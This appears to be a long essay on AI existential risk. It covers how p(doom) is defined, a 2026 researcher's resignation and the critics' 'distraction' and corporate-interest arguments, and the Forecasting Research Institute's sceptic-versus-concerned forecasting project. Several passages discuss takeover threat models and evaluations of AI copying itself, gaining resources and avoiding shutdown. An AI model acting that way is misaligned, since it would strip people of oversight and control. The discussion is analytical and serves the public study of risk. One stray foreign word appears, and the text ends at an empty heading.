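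Small harms can combine into a large risk if they weaken safeguards that back each other up. Suppose a country recovers from a blackout if at least one of three things still works: its markets, its communications or public trust. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, all three fail in one blackout in 1,000. If AI raises each chance to 50%, all three fail in one blackout in eight. Each safeguard is then five times as likely to fail, but total failure is 125 times as likely. If this is right, work on misinformation or job losses also reduces existential risk.

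Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations and kept its ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but not to expect it to kill everyone. The people who depend least on power grids and world trade would be the least affected. Their dispersal, which made RAND's team less worried about nuclear war, would protect them here too. Accumulative risk is therefore a more convincing route to existential catastrophe in the wide sense than to extinction.

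### One forecast, several p(doom)s

On the *Doom Debates* podcast in November 2026, host Liron Shapira debated Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker and optimistic AI commentator (not the Arvind Narayanan of *AI as Normal Technology*). Prakash Narayanan gave a 5% chance that machines will have replaced every human body by 2050. He put his p(doom) for the same period at "literally zero", although when Shapira first asked, he had said zero to perhaps 5%.

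A person who moves into a machine might survive the move, or might die and leave a copy behind. If people survive it, then everyone moving into machines need not be doom, but if it kills them, a 5% chance that everyone moves is a 5% chance of extinction.

Prakash Narayanan puts the probability at zero because he sees AI as a "multiplayer game". Somebody has to pay for every data centre, and building takes time, so he argues that no single AI can take control of the future. That is a reasonable argument against a sudden takeover by one system. It doesn't rule out the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, in which many AI-run firms compete, pay for their own data centres and leave people with less and less. A probability of exactly zero is also hard to defend for any forecast about an unfamiliar technology, because by the rules of probability no later evidence could raise it.

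Shapira had a different kind of mismatch with Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University. Vardi thought it very unlikely that AI would decide to eliminate people, but he worried about what purpose humanity would have if machines did everything. A question about extinction alone would miss his main concern. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a stricter version of that concern, in which people stay numerous and prosperous, and might still hold elections, but have lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic way of getting it back.

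An invented forecast shows how much the choice of outcomes matters.

| Outcome | Probability | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 2% | Yes | Yes |
| Machines replace every human body | 5% | Only if the people do not survive the change | Only if the result is a great loss |
| People live comfortably but permanently lose their influence | 10% | No | Yes |
| Most people die, and the survivors rebuild | 3% | No | No |

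Someone with this forecast could report a p(doom) of 2% or 7% for extinction, 12% or 17% for existential catastrophe, or 20% for all four outcomes together. Time limits add to the confusion. A forecast that ends in 2050 or 2100 may leave out slow routes, and sceptical and concerned forecasters who worked together nearly agreed about the next thousand years.

### What would be lost

People who agree on all the probabilities can still disagree about how bad extinction would be. The losses would include the lives of about 8.2 billion people, everyone who would have lived later, and whatever those later people would have made or discovered.

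Suppose that delaying an AI system by a year would lower the risk of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, but five million people would die because medical treatments arrived later. Someone who counts only people alive today would calculate that the delay saves 4.1 million lives on average, slightly fewer than would be lost. Someone who also counts 100 billion future people would add another 50 million lives saved and clearly favor the delay, even if the two agreed on everything about AI.

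Extinction could happen without cutting anyone's life short. People might come to prefer AI companions and stop having children, and the last generation might live comfortably to 100. Little would have gone wrong if only harm to living people matters, but if future generations matter too, their loss would be as great as in a massacre. Many people would also regret the end of their families, languages and traditions, regardless of how many future lives were lost.

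The same difference affects how much it matters whether a takeover kills everyone. Greenblatt says that someone who raises their estimate of the chance of literal extinction after a takeover from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't change what they do very much. That makes sense if most of the loss comes from humanity losing its future, which happens either way. A parent whose main concern is that their children survive could reasonably care a great deal about whether extinction follows.

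Machine successors can't make up for the deaths of people now living, just as the birth of a happy stranger doesn't make up for a murder. They might make up for some of the loss of future generations if they were conscious, had good lives and continued things that people valued, though nobody knows how to check whether a machine is conscious. Kasirzadeh points out that Bostrom defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life", while she follows Toby Ord and refers to humanity. If a thriving civilisation of machines replaced us, that might therefore not be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but it would be by Ord's. Consent matters too. Prakash Narayanan thinks people might give up their bodies, but he told Shapira that destroying humanity to speed up AI would be "beyond the pale".

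Whether a person survives a move into a machine is a conceptual question, so the two sides could agree on every fact about the procedure and still disagree about the answer. How much weight future people deserve is a question of value. But how long machines will need people is a matter of forecasting, and researchers could track it by counting the hours of human work that go into building and running a data centre, including mining, chip manufacturing and repairs. If that number stayed high as AI improved, critics whose argument relies on trade would have a stronger case. If it fell towards zero, people would be losing the protection of being needed, even if AI systems were still behaving well.

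## The resignation of Jacob Coxon and the charge of distraction

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press were afraid in private. He wanted American companies to agree to pace their work. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

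The same evening Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping a superintelligence under human control. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts had 169 million views by 13 September. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Researchers had been estimating the risk of extinction for years, but most of the posts' audience had never seen such an estimate.

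Many critics replied without discussing the estimates. They argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, benefits AI companies, and lets the people who build AI decide who counts as an AI expert.

### The critics' case

In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a similar argument when Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. According to Focal News' *UW's Emily Bender* (2026), she warned that hype steers regulators towards hypothetical dangers while workers, communities and public services already face real ones.

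Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, gives one of the best examples. In the spring of 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely reported that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials realised the mistake. This danger did not require an AI that was clever or had goals of its own. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* adds that talk about what AI might one day decide to do draws attention away from its makers' current choices.

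The argument about corporate interest has two versions. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), thinks that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. Others think the companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of AI, told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the companies' warnings are a ploy for "regulatory capture", meaning shaping regulation to suit the firms it is supposed to control. She said the companies should be liable under existing laws.

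Yann LeCun has the most developed version of this worry. In an interview reported in Observer's *Meta's Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025), he said the biggest danger was that AI would mediate every digital interaction. If a handful of companies owned those systems, they could influence what everyone reads and believes. He wants many open systems so that people can choose among them as they do among newspapers. He fears that warnings about extinction will lead governments to ban the open models that would make this choice possible.

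The argument about expertise is more basic. The science writer Philip Ball complains in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that the people making the technology must know best. He quotes Bender, who regrets "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

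The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

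Each participant saw either five headlines with short introductions or no headlines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and another about its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

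The headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction claim were true of individuals, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms. The table shows how that concern differed from that of people who saw no headlines. The P-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

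| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

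Six of the seven estimates are positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only the first is clearly different from zero. The exception is a fall of 0.42 points in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. That result narrowly misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and it did not recur in the larger third study. A calculation from the third study's unadjusted P-value suggests that its results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points. Whichever headlines they had read, people in that study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

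This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants answered immediately after a single, brief exposure to headlines, and they could rate every danger highly, whereas a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose. Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which is Bender's worry.

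The evidence about institutions is thinner, but much of it also counts against the charge of distraction. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills about deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. After Coxon's resignation, even The Contrarian, which argues that the alarm suits the industry, welcomed serious talk of regulation from more lawmakers. Voters did not forget about jobs either. In polling quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, 80% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause widespread job losses, and 64% that it could threaten humanity's survival.

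Distraction could still happen in particular places. A foundation with a fixed budget might move money from studying biased hiring software to studying superintelligence, whatever the public thinks. Researchers could check how common this is by comparing grants, hearings and regulators' staffing before and after September 2026.

### Who gains from the warnings

The simplest version of the corporate-interest argument is that company leaders do not believe what they say. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) presents strong evidence against this: many researchers with no company to promote are just as worried, including most of those in a large survey of mainly academic scientists. Yoshua Bengio is a good example. Geoffrey Hinton, Alexander's other main example, is slightly weaker because he worked at Google until 2023, though he left so he could speak freely.

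Several people have also made sacrifices to give the warning. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and Coxon probably gave up more.

Alexander's best evidence is that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence eight years before he helped to found Anthropic, so he can hardly have invented the fear to protect the company. A 62-page record of a discussion of that danger between Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others is dated 27 October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate.

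Seymour's version also has to explain why the advertising works so badly. Mowshowitz cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development, and says companies discourage current employees from talking about extinction, which is hard to square with an advertising campaign. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) reports that LeCun, who has no wish to defend Anthropic, told *Fortune* that saying AI could kill everyone was the worst marketing campaign imaginable. A message that frightens voters might still impress investors, and Anthropic's flotation valued it at about $1.5 trillion. But fast-growing revenue would also explain much of that, so the valuation alone doesn't show whether fear helped.

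Sincerity does not remove the conflict of interest. People who honestly think AI is a minor technology have little reason to found a laboratory, and those who think nobody should build it will refuse to. Someone who thinks it is both enormously powerful and dangerous in careless hands has a reason to build it first. The laboratories could therefore end up under leaders whose beliefs suit their business, even if nobody lied. LeCun's description of Amodei in an interview is consistent with this, since he called him deluded but honest, according to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*. By 22 November he was less generous. In a post quoted by NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, he wrote that Amodei had exaggerated the dangers since GPT-2 to make open models illegal and stay in control himself, although the record from 2013 counts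 against that accusation.

Rules proposed out of honest belief can also favour large firms. If every developer had to spend $50 million a year on safety tests, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and one with $100 million would spend half. A limit on the pace of progress could have a similar effect. If the leader scores 100 on a measure of capability, its rival scores 80, and the law lets each gain 10 points a year, the rival never catches up. The rival could catch up if the limit applied only above 100, so how lawmakers write the rule matters more than why someone proposed it.

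Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, sets out the five principles for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model, and the government could block it. The principles also include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. These rules would bind Anthropic too, and Amodei says the company has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Hot Air objects that the outside evaluators would come from a small circle of people with financial and family ties to Anthropic. This objection would be much weaker if the law barred evaluators from taking money from the companies they test or those companies' investors.

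Amodei denies wanting to ban open models and says Anthropic never advocated it. He has said that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good when anyone can download them. He objects to releasing dangerous models because the developer can then no longer monitor them or withdraw access. LeCun also has a business interest, since he runs an AI company that competes with the large laboratories. Disqualifying people from this argument because of their interests would exclude almost everyone who builds AI.

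Some of the concerned also make the corporate-interest charge. They think that the fear of extinction is justified and that Anthropic profits from it. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* reports that Max Tegmark, Nate Soares and others signed a statement shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, accusing the company of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions.

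### What building AI teaches

Unlike outsiders, engineers at an AI company see new models months before release, watch safety methods succeed or fail, and know how much time their employer allows for testing. When Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligence, he was describing his own workplace and speciality. That statement deserves more trust than his estimate of the risk of extinction, and it would alarm even someone who put that risk at 1%.

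Coxon's evidence was less specific. He produced no hidden document or incident, as amuseonx points out in *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter that defends the White House adviser David Sacks. When *WIRED* asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet." He was forecasting what competition would make the companies do. People who work at those companies are worth listening to on that question, but historians of arms races and economists who study industries may know as much about it.

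Building AI teaches even less about how people might die. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* repeats Marcus's point that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields they expect extinction to come from. A model's training records can't show how fast a new disease would spread or whether remote islands would escape it.

Suppose an engineer gives an 80% chance that superhuman AI arrives within ten years, then a 50% chance to each of three further steps: that it has dangerous goals, that it defeats human resistance, and that everyone dies as a result. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of extinction. If specialists in epidemics and food supplies persuaded her that the last step had only a 5% chance, her total would fall to 1%, even if she had been right about everything she was trained to judge. They might instead persuade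 her to raise that figure. Her lack of expertise means the 10% could be too high or too low, which is no reason for critics to replace it with zero.

Agreement among insiders is also weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who formed their views independently. People who expect superintelligence are more likely to apply for these jobs, and colleagues hear the same arguments at work. But Marcus, who thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI will do soon, still found his account of the laboratories plausible and disturbing.

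Bender and Ball are right that people who build AI should not be the only experts on its effects. Nurses know how a hospital uses a diagnostic program, and tenants know what happens when software rejects their applications, which is a good reason to invite them to the hearing. But that knowledge does not make them better judges of whether a future system would resist shutdown. Forecasting something that has never happened is as hard for a linguist or a journalist as it is for an engineer.

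### Motives and the size of the risk

All three of the critics' claims could be true and the danger still be real. Suppose the only company that sells flood barriers in a valley warns that the dam will break. The dam may still break even if the company's sales rise, the council stops repairing the roads, and newspapers interview only the company's engineers. Conversely, AI might never come close to killing everyone even if university researchers who own no shares warned of extinction, legislators dealt with deepfakes in the same week, and reporters consulted every relevant profession.

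Motives affect how much a warning should change someone's mind. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is large. If companies would warn the public 90% of the time when the danger was large and 30% of the time when it was small, a warning should raise the reader's estimate to 25%. If they would warn 90% of the time in either case, because warnings are good for business, the estimate should stay at 10%. Proof of a selfish motive therefore means the warning is not evidence of danger, but it does not lower the estimate below 10% or affect evidence from other sources, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

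Whether discussing extinction is a distraction also depends partly on how likely extinction is, which is the question the charge is supposed to help people avoid. An afternoon's hearing on extinction is a waste if the chance is one in a million, but a reasonable use of time if it is one in ten. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) identify disagreement about the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the main differences between researchers who concentrate on present harms and those who concentrate on future ones. This disagreement influences how urgent each group thinks the problem is, how each wants to divide resources, and whether each believes the other is acting in good faith.

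### Policies both camps can support

Bristow and colleagues find that the two groups already favour many of the same policies. Both think companies rarely take responsibility seriously enough voluntarily, and both want stronger regulation and assessments of a system's effects before it causes harm. Independent testing would also address both groups' concerns, since an outside evaluator could check in the same round of tests whether a model shows racial bias and whether it would help design a pathogen.

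Kasirzadeh's point that reducing present harms can also reduce existential risk gives the camps another reason to work together. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a similar argument about AI already in use. In the case of the Chinese ship, for example, a rule that an officer must check the sources of any AI-written intelligence report before planes take off would reduce an immediate danger and slightly lower the risk of nuclear war.

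Gebru's preferred remedy, liability, would help both camps up to a point. A company that has to pay when its chatbot defames someone or its AI agents break into a business has a reason to prevent both. But no company can pay more than it is worth. If a product had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $100 billion, but a company worth $1.5 trillion could expect to lose at most $15 billion. Nobody could enforce liability after an extinction. The concerned therefore have reason to support liability but also to want some checks before training or release.

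The camps also have political reasons to cooperate. In October 2025 some commentators urged safety advocates to support overriding state AI laws in exchange for a federal law on the most advanced AI, even if that meant sacrificing their allies. Shakeel Hashim argued against this in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. He expected campaigners on child safety and jobs to have more public support soon, and safety advocates to need their help later. Safety advocates could instead agree to override state laws only on the dangers that the federal law covered.

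LeCun and Coxon are less likely to agree about open models or limits on the pace of research. LeCun thinks such limits would produce the concentration of power he fears most, while Coxon thinks the lack of them could kill everyone. Part of their disagreement is a forecast that could be tested two years after a licensing law took effect, by counting how many developers still competed at the frontier and how many had given up because of the cost. A sharp fall in the number of competitors would support LeCun's fear about regulation, but it would not show that the danger had been exaggerated.

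Another part of the disagreement depends on what "existential risk" means. When Gebru calls the companies' chief executives the real existential risk, she is talking about people having too much power, not about everyone dying. Many of the concerned would accept the term only if nobody could ever take that power back. She might be just as determined to stop the executives even if voters and courts could still take it back.

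## What happened when sceptics and the concerned forecast together

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict uncertain events, paid 22 people to debate extinction risk from AI in private. People who debate it publicly have an audience to please and little reason to concede anything. Half of the participants thought AI very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other half thought it a serious possibility. Two months later each side could explain what the other believed, but their typical estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

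### The tournament behind it

FRI had already run a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The participants were specialists in various dangers and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. FRI rewarded them for persuading one another. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. For any catastrophe caused by AI, including ones with survivors, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

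Neither group persuaded the other much. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before, and that even a clever person couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant complained that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI designed the 2023 project partly to test these explanations.

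### Eleven on each side

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call their project an adversarial collaboration, a kind of research in which opponents learn to describe each other's views fairly and then agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds.

FRI invited sceptics who had put extinction below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. For the concerned group, it looked for people likely to put existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Most were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject. The two groups therefore show how able people on each side reason, not how common either view is. Several sceptics disliked that label because they considered even a 1% risk high.

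Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. On the calls, each person summarised the other's views, and then the two looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read the case for concern and questioned specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

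"Existential catastrophe" meant only extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. Neither a permanent tyranny over billions of people nor a future in which everyone chose to become digital would have counted. The second possibility made Prakash Narayanan's p(doom) hard to interpret.

### What eight weeks changed

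| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but argument seems to have caused little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4 appeared. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, so the group's median rose slightly while its mean fell.

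Misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap very well, because the two groups gave similar lists when FRI asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. Both groups said the best arguments for low risk were that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. They said the best arguments for high risk were that alignment is difficult, progress is fast, and competition makes developers careless.

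In Field's survey, the least worried people knew the least about safety research, but FRI's results weaken the case that ignorance explains doubt. FRI's sceptics had studied the arguments, spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned participants, and remained sceptical. However, people can summarise an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and three of the 11 concerned participants said they were dissatisfied with the sceptics.

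FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics, so the dispute was not mainly about whether a few people would survive.

### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. All but one had a deadline around 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high they would consider the risk by 2100 if the answer were "yes".

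A useful crux has to be uncertain as well as important. Two deadly AI disasters, the second worse than the first, would alarm most sceptics, but they gave this only about a 0.2% chance of happening by 2030. So they did not expect to learn much from the question.

Rosenberg and colleagues use the *value of information* to measure how far a person expects the answer to a question to move their estimate. In their example, Alice puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate to 28% if it did and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. Weighted by their probabilities, these two figures must average 20%, because if she expected her estimate to rise on average, she should already have raised it.

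The score for her question is

0.35 × D(0.28, 0.20) + 0.65 × D(0.157, 0.20),

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) measures how far an estimate has moved from q to p. The score comes to 0.0104. A crystal ball that told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.500, so her question is worth about 2% of a crystal ball. The concerned group's best 2030 question scored only slightly better, at 2.4%.

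A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much closer the answer to a question should bring two people's forecasts. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes an economic explosion by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about whether the explosion will happen, so by 2030 they should almost agree about extinction. FRI found no question whose answer would bring people this close to agreement.

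The table gives median answers to some of the questions it did find. "Risk" means the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, and each pair of figures gives the concerned group's median first.

| By 2030, will... | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
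| the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
| major powers be at war with each other for at least a year? | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| AI write 10,000 lines of code reliably without bugs? | 65% / 70% | 25% / 0.12% | 16% / 0.12% |
| AI solve one of a list of famous mathematical problems? | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% |

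The sceptics gave a slightly higher probability than the concerned did that AI would write reliable code, and twice the probability that it would solve a famous mathematical problem. But the median sceptic considered neither achievement to be evidence about existential catastrophe.

Among the 2030 questions, the most informative for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The median sceptic wanted to know what superforecasters would think but gave no weight to the opinions of alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is mere deference, since if people whose reasoning you respect become worried, they have probably seen something that would worry you too.

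### Why the best question would close only about one point

The question that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by 31 December 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being switched off outside a controlled setting. FRI compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. One of the two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 pairs, and the runner-up was best for only seven.

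Rosenberg and colleagues work through the middle pair, whom they call Yael and Blake.

| | Chance of yes | Risk now | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Gap, in points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

A "yes" would make Yael and Blake disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A "no" would narrow the gap between them by only 3.5 points.

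To average these outcomes, FRI combined the pair's probabilities of a "yes" by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gave 22.17%. The expected gap is then about 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, one point less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues report 21.48 points, a reduction of 1.22 points or 5.35%, probably because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale instead of by subtraction.

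Even that point depends on combining the two people's probabilities. Using Yael's 31.5% alone leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points, because Yael's two possible future estimates must average out to the present one. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than Yael does. A question can close a large gap only if two people strongly disagree about its answer but agree about what that answer would mean.

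Another pair, Flint and Riley, came closer to this. Flint, a sceptic, gave a 1% chance of "yes" and Riley gave 55%, so learning the answer would remove about 23% of their disagreement.

The median sceptic would move further than Blake if the event happened, from 0.1% to 1%, but gave it only a 1% chance. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise it to 1%, because the estimate would then already have to be above 0.1%.

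Participants also disagreed about whether a "yes" would be bad news. Some of the concerned thought it would be reassuring if evaluators caught these abilities by 2030, because governments might then respond in time. One sceptic pointed out that a model might barely pass all three tests and never harm anyone.

Resolving other questions would increase disagreement. Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if alignment researchers halved theirs, and rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. The most likely answer was "no", so FRI expected this question to widen their disagreement by about a tenth.

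Faster economic growth was also a poor crux, in this case because participants disagreed about how it would affect the risk. Ten said that world economic growth of more than 15% in at least one year before 2070 would make existential catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was near. The two groups also disagreed about whether the growth would happen, with the median concerned participant giving it a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, but finding out who was right would not resolve their disagreement about risk.

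### A thousand years of harm

The two sides came closest when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. These harms included human extinction caused by AI, whether deliberate, accidental or through human misuse. They also included AI halving the human population, and AI causing average well-being to fall below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned gave a median chance of 40% that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

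| When at least one of the harms happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The columns do not add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median. The concerned expect most of the danger to come this century, whereas the sceptics expect it to be spread over the whole period.

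80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* fairly presents this result as a sign that even sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe, but it does not mean that sceptics give extinction a 30% chance. Their median forecasts for this century were 0.02% for AI causing extinction deliberately, 0.01% for accidental extinction and 0.03% for extinction through human misuse. Most of their 7.6% must therefore come from outcomes that people survive. They put a large fall in well-being through misuse at 4%, twice the concerned median. The concerned group's medians for extinction were 12%, 3% and 0.5%, so the groups disagree by far the most about AI killing everyone without a human wanting it to.

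The groups also expect very different things to happen after AI becomes powerful. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

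Sceptics gave several reasons for this long delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be important and hard to automate, as happened with self-driving cars. Physical skills might take much longer than mental ones. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

### Two ways of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from habits of thought that have little to do with AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that detailed theories about the future are usually wrong. The concerned tended to start from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after people arrived. According to 80,000 Hours, whose staff interviewed the FRI economist Ezra Karger, sceptics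 also see the world as more resilient than the concerned do.

A concerned participant called Teshi named the two styles of argument "default-success" and "default-failure". In the first, a sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, multiplies their probabilities and gets a small chance of extinction, while in the second, a concerned person lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive and gets a small chance of survival. Soares criticised Carlsmith's six-premise argument for using the default-success style. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will kill everyone or that people will go on living safely beside something much cleverer than they are.

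This helps explain why eight weeks of discussion changed so little. Even if a concerned participant answered every objection to a theory of how AI might seek power, a sceptic could still think such theories are a poor guide. The concerned participant could også respond to a sceptic's many examples of failed predictions of disaster by saying that nobody had built a rival to human intelligence before.

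### The forecasts since 2023

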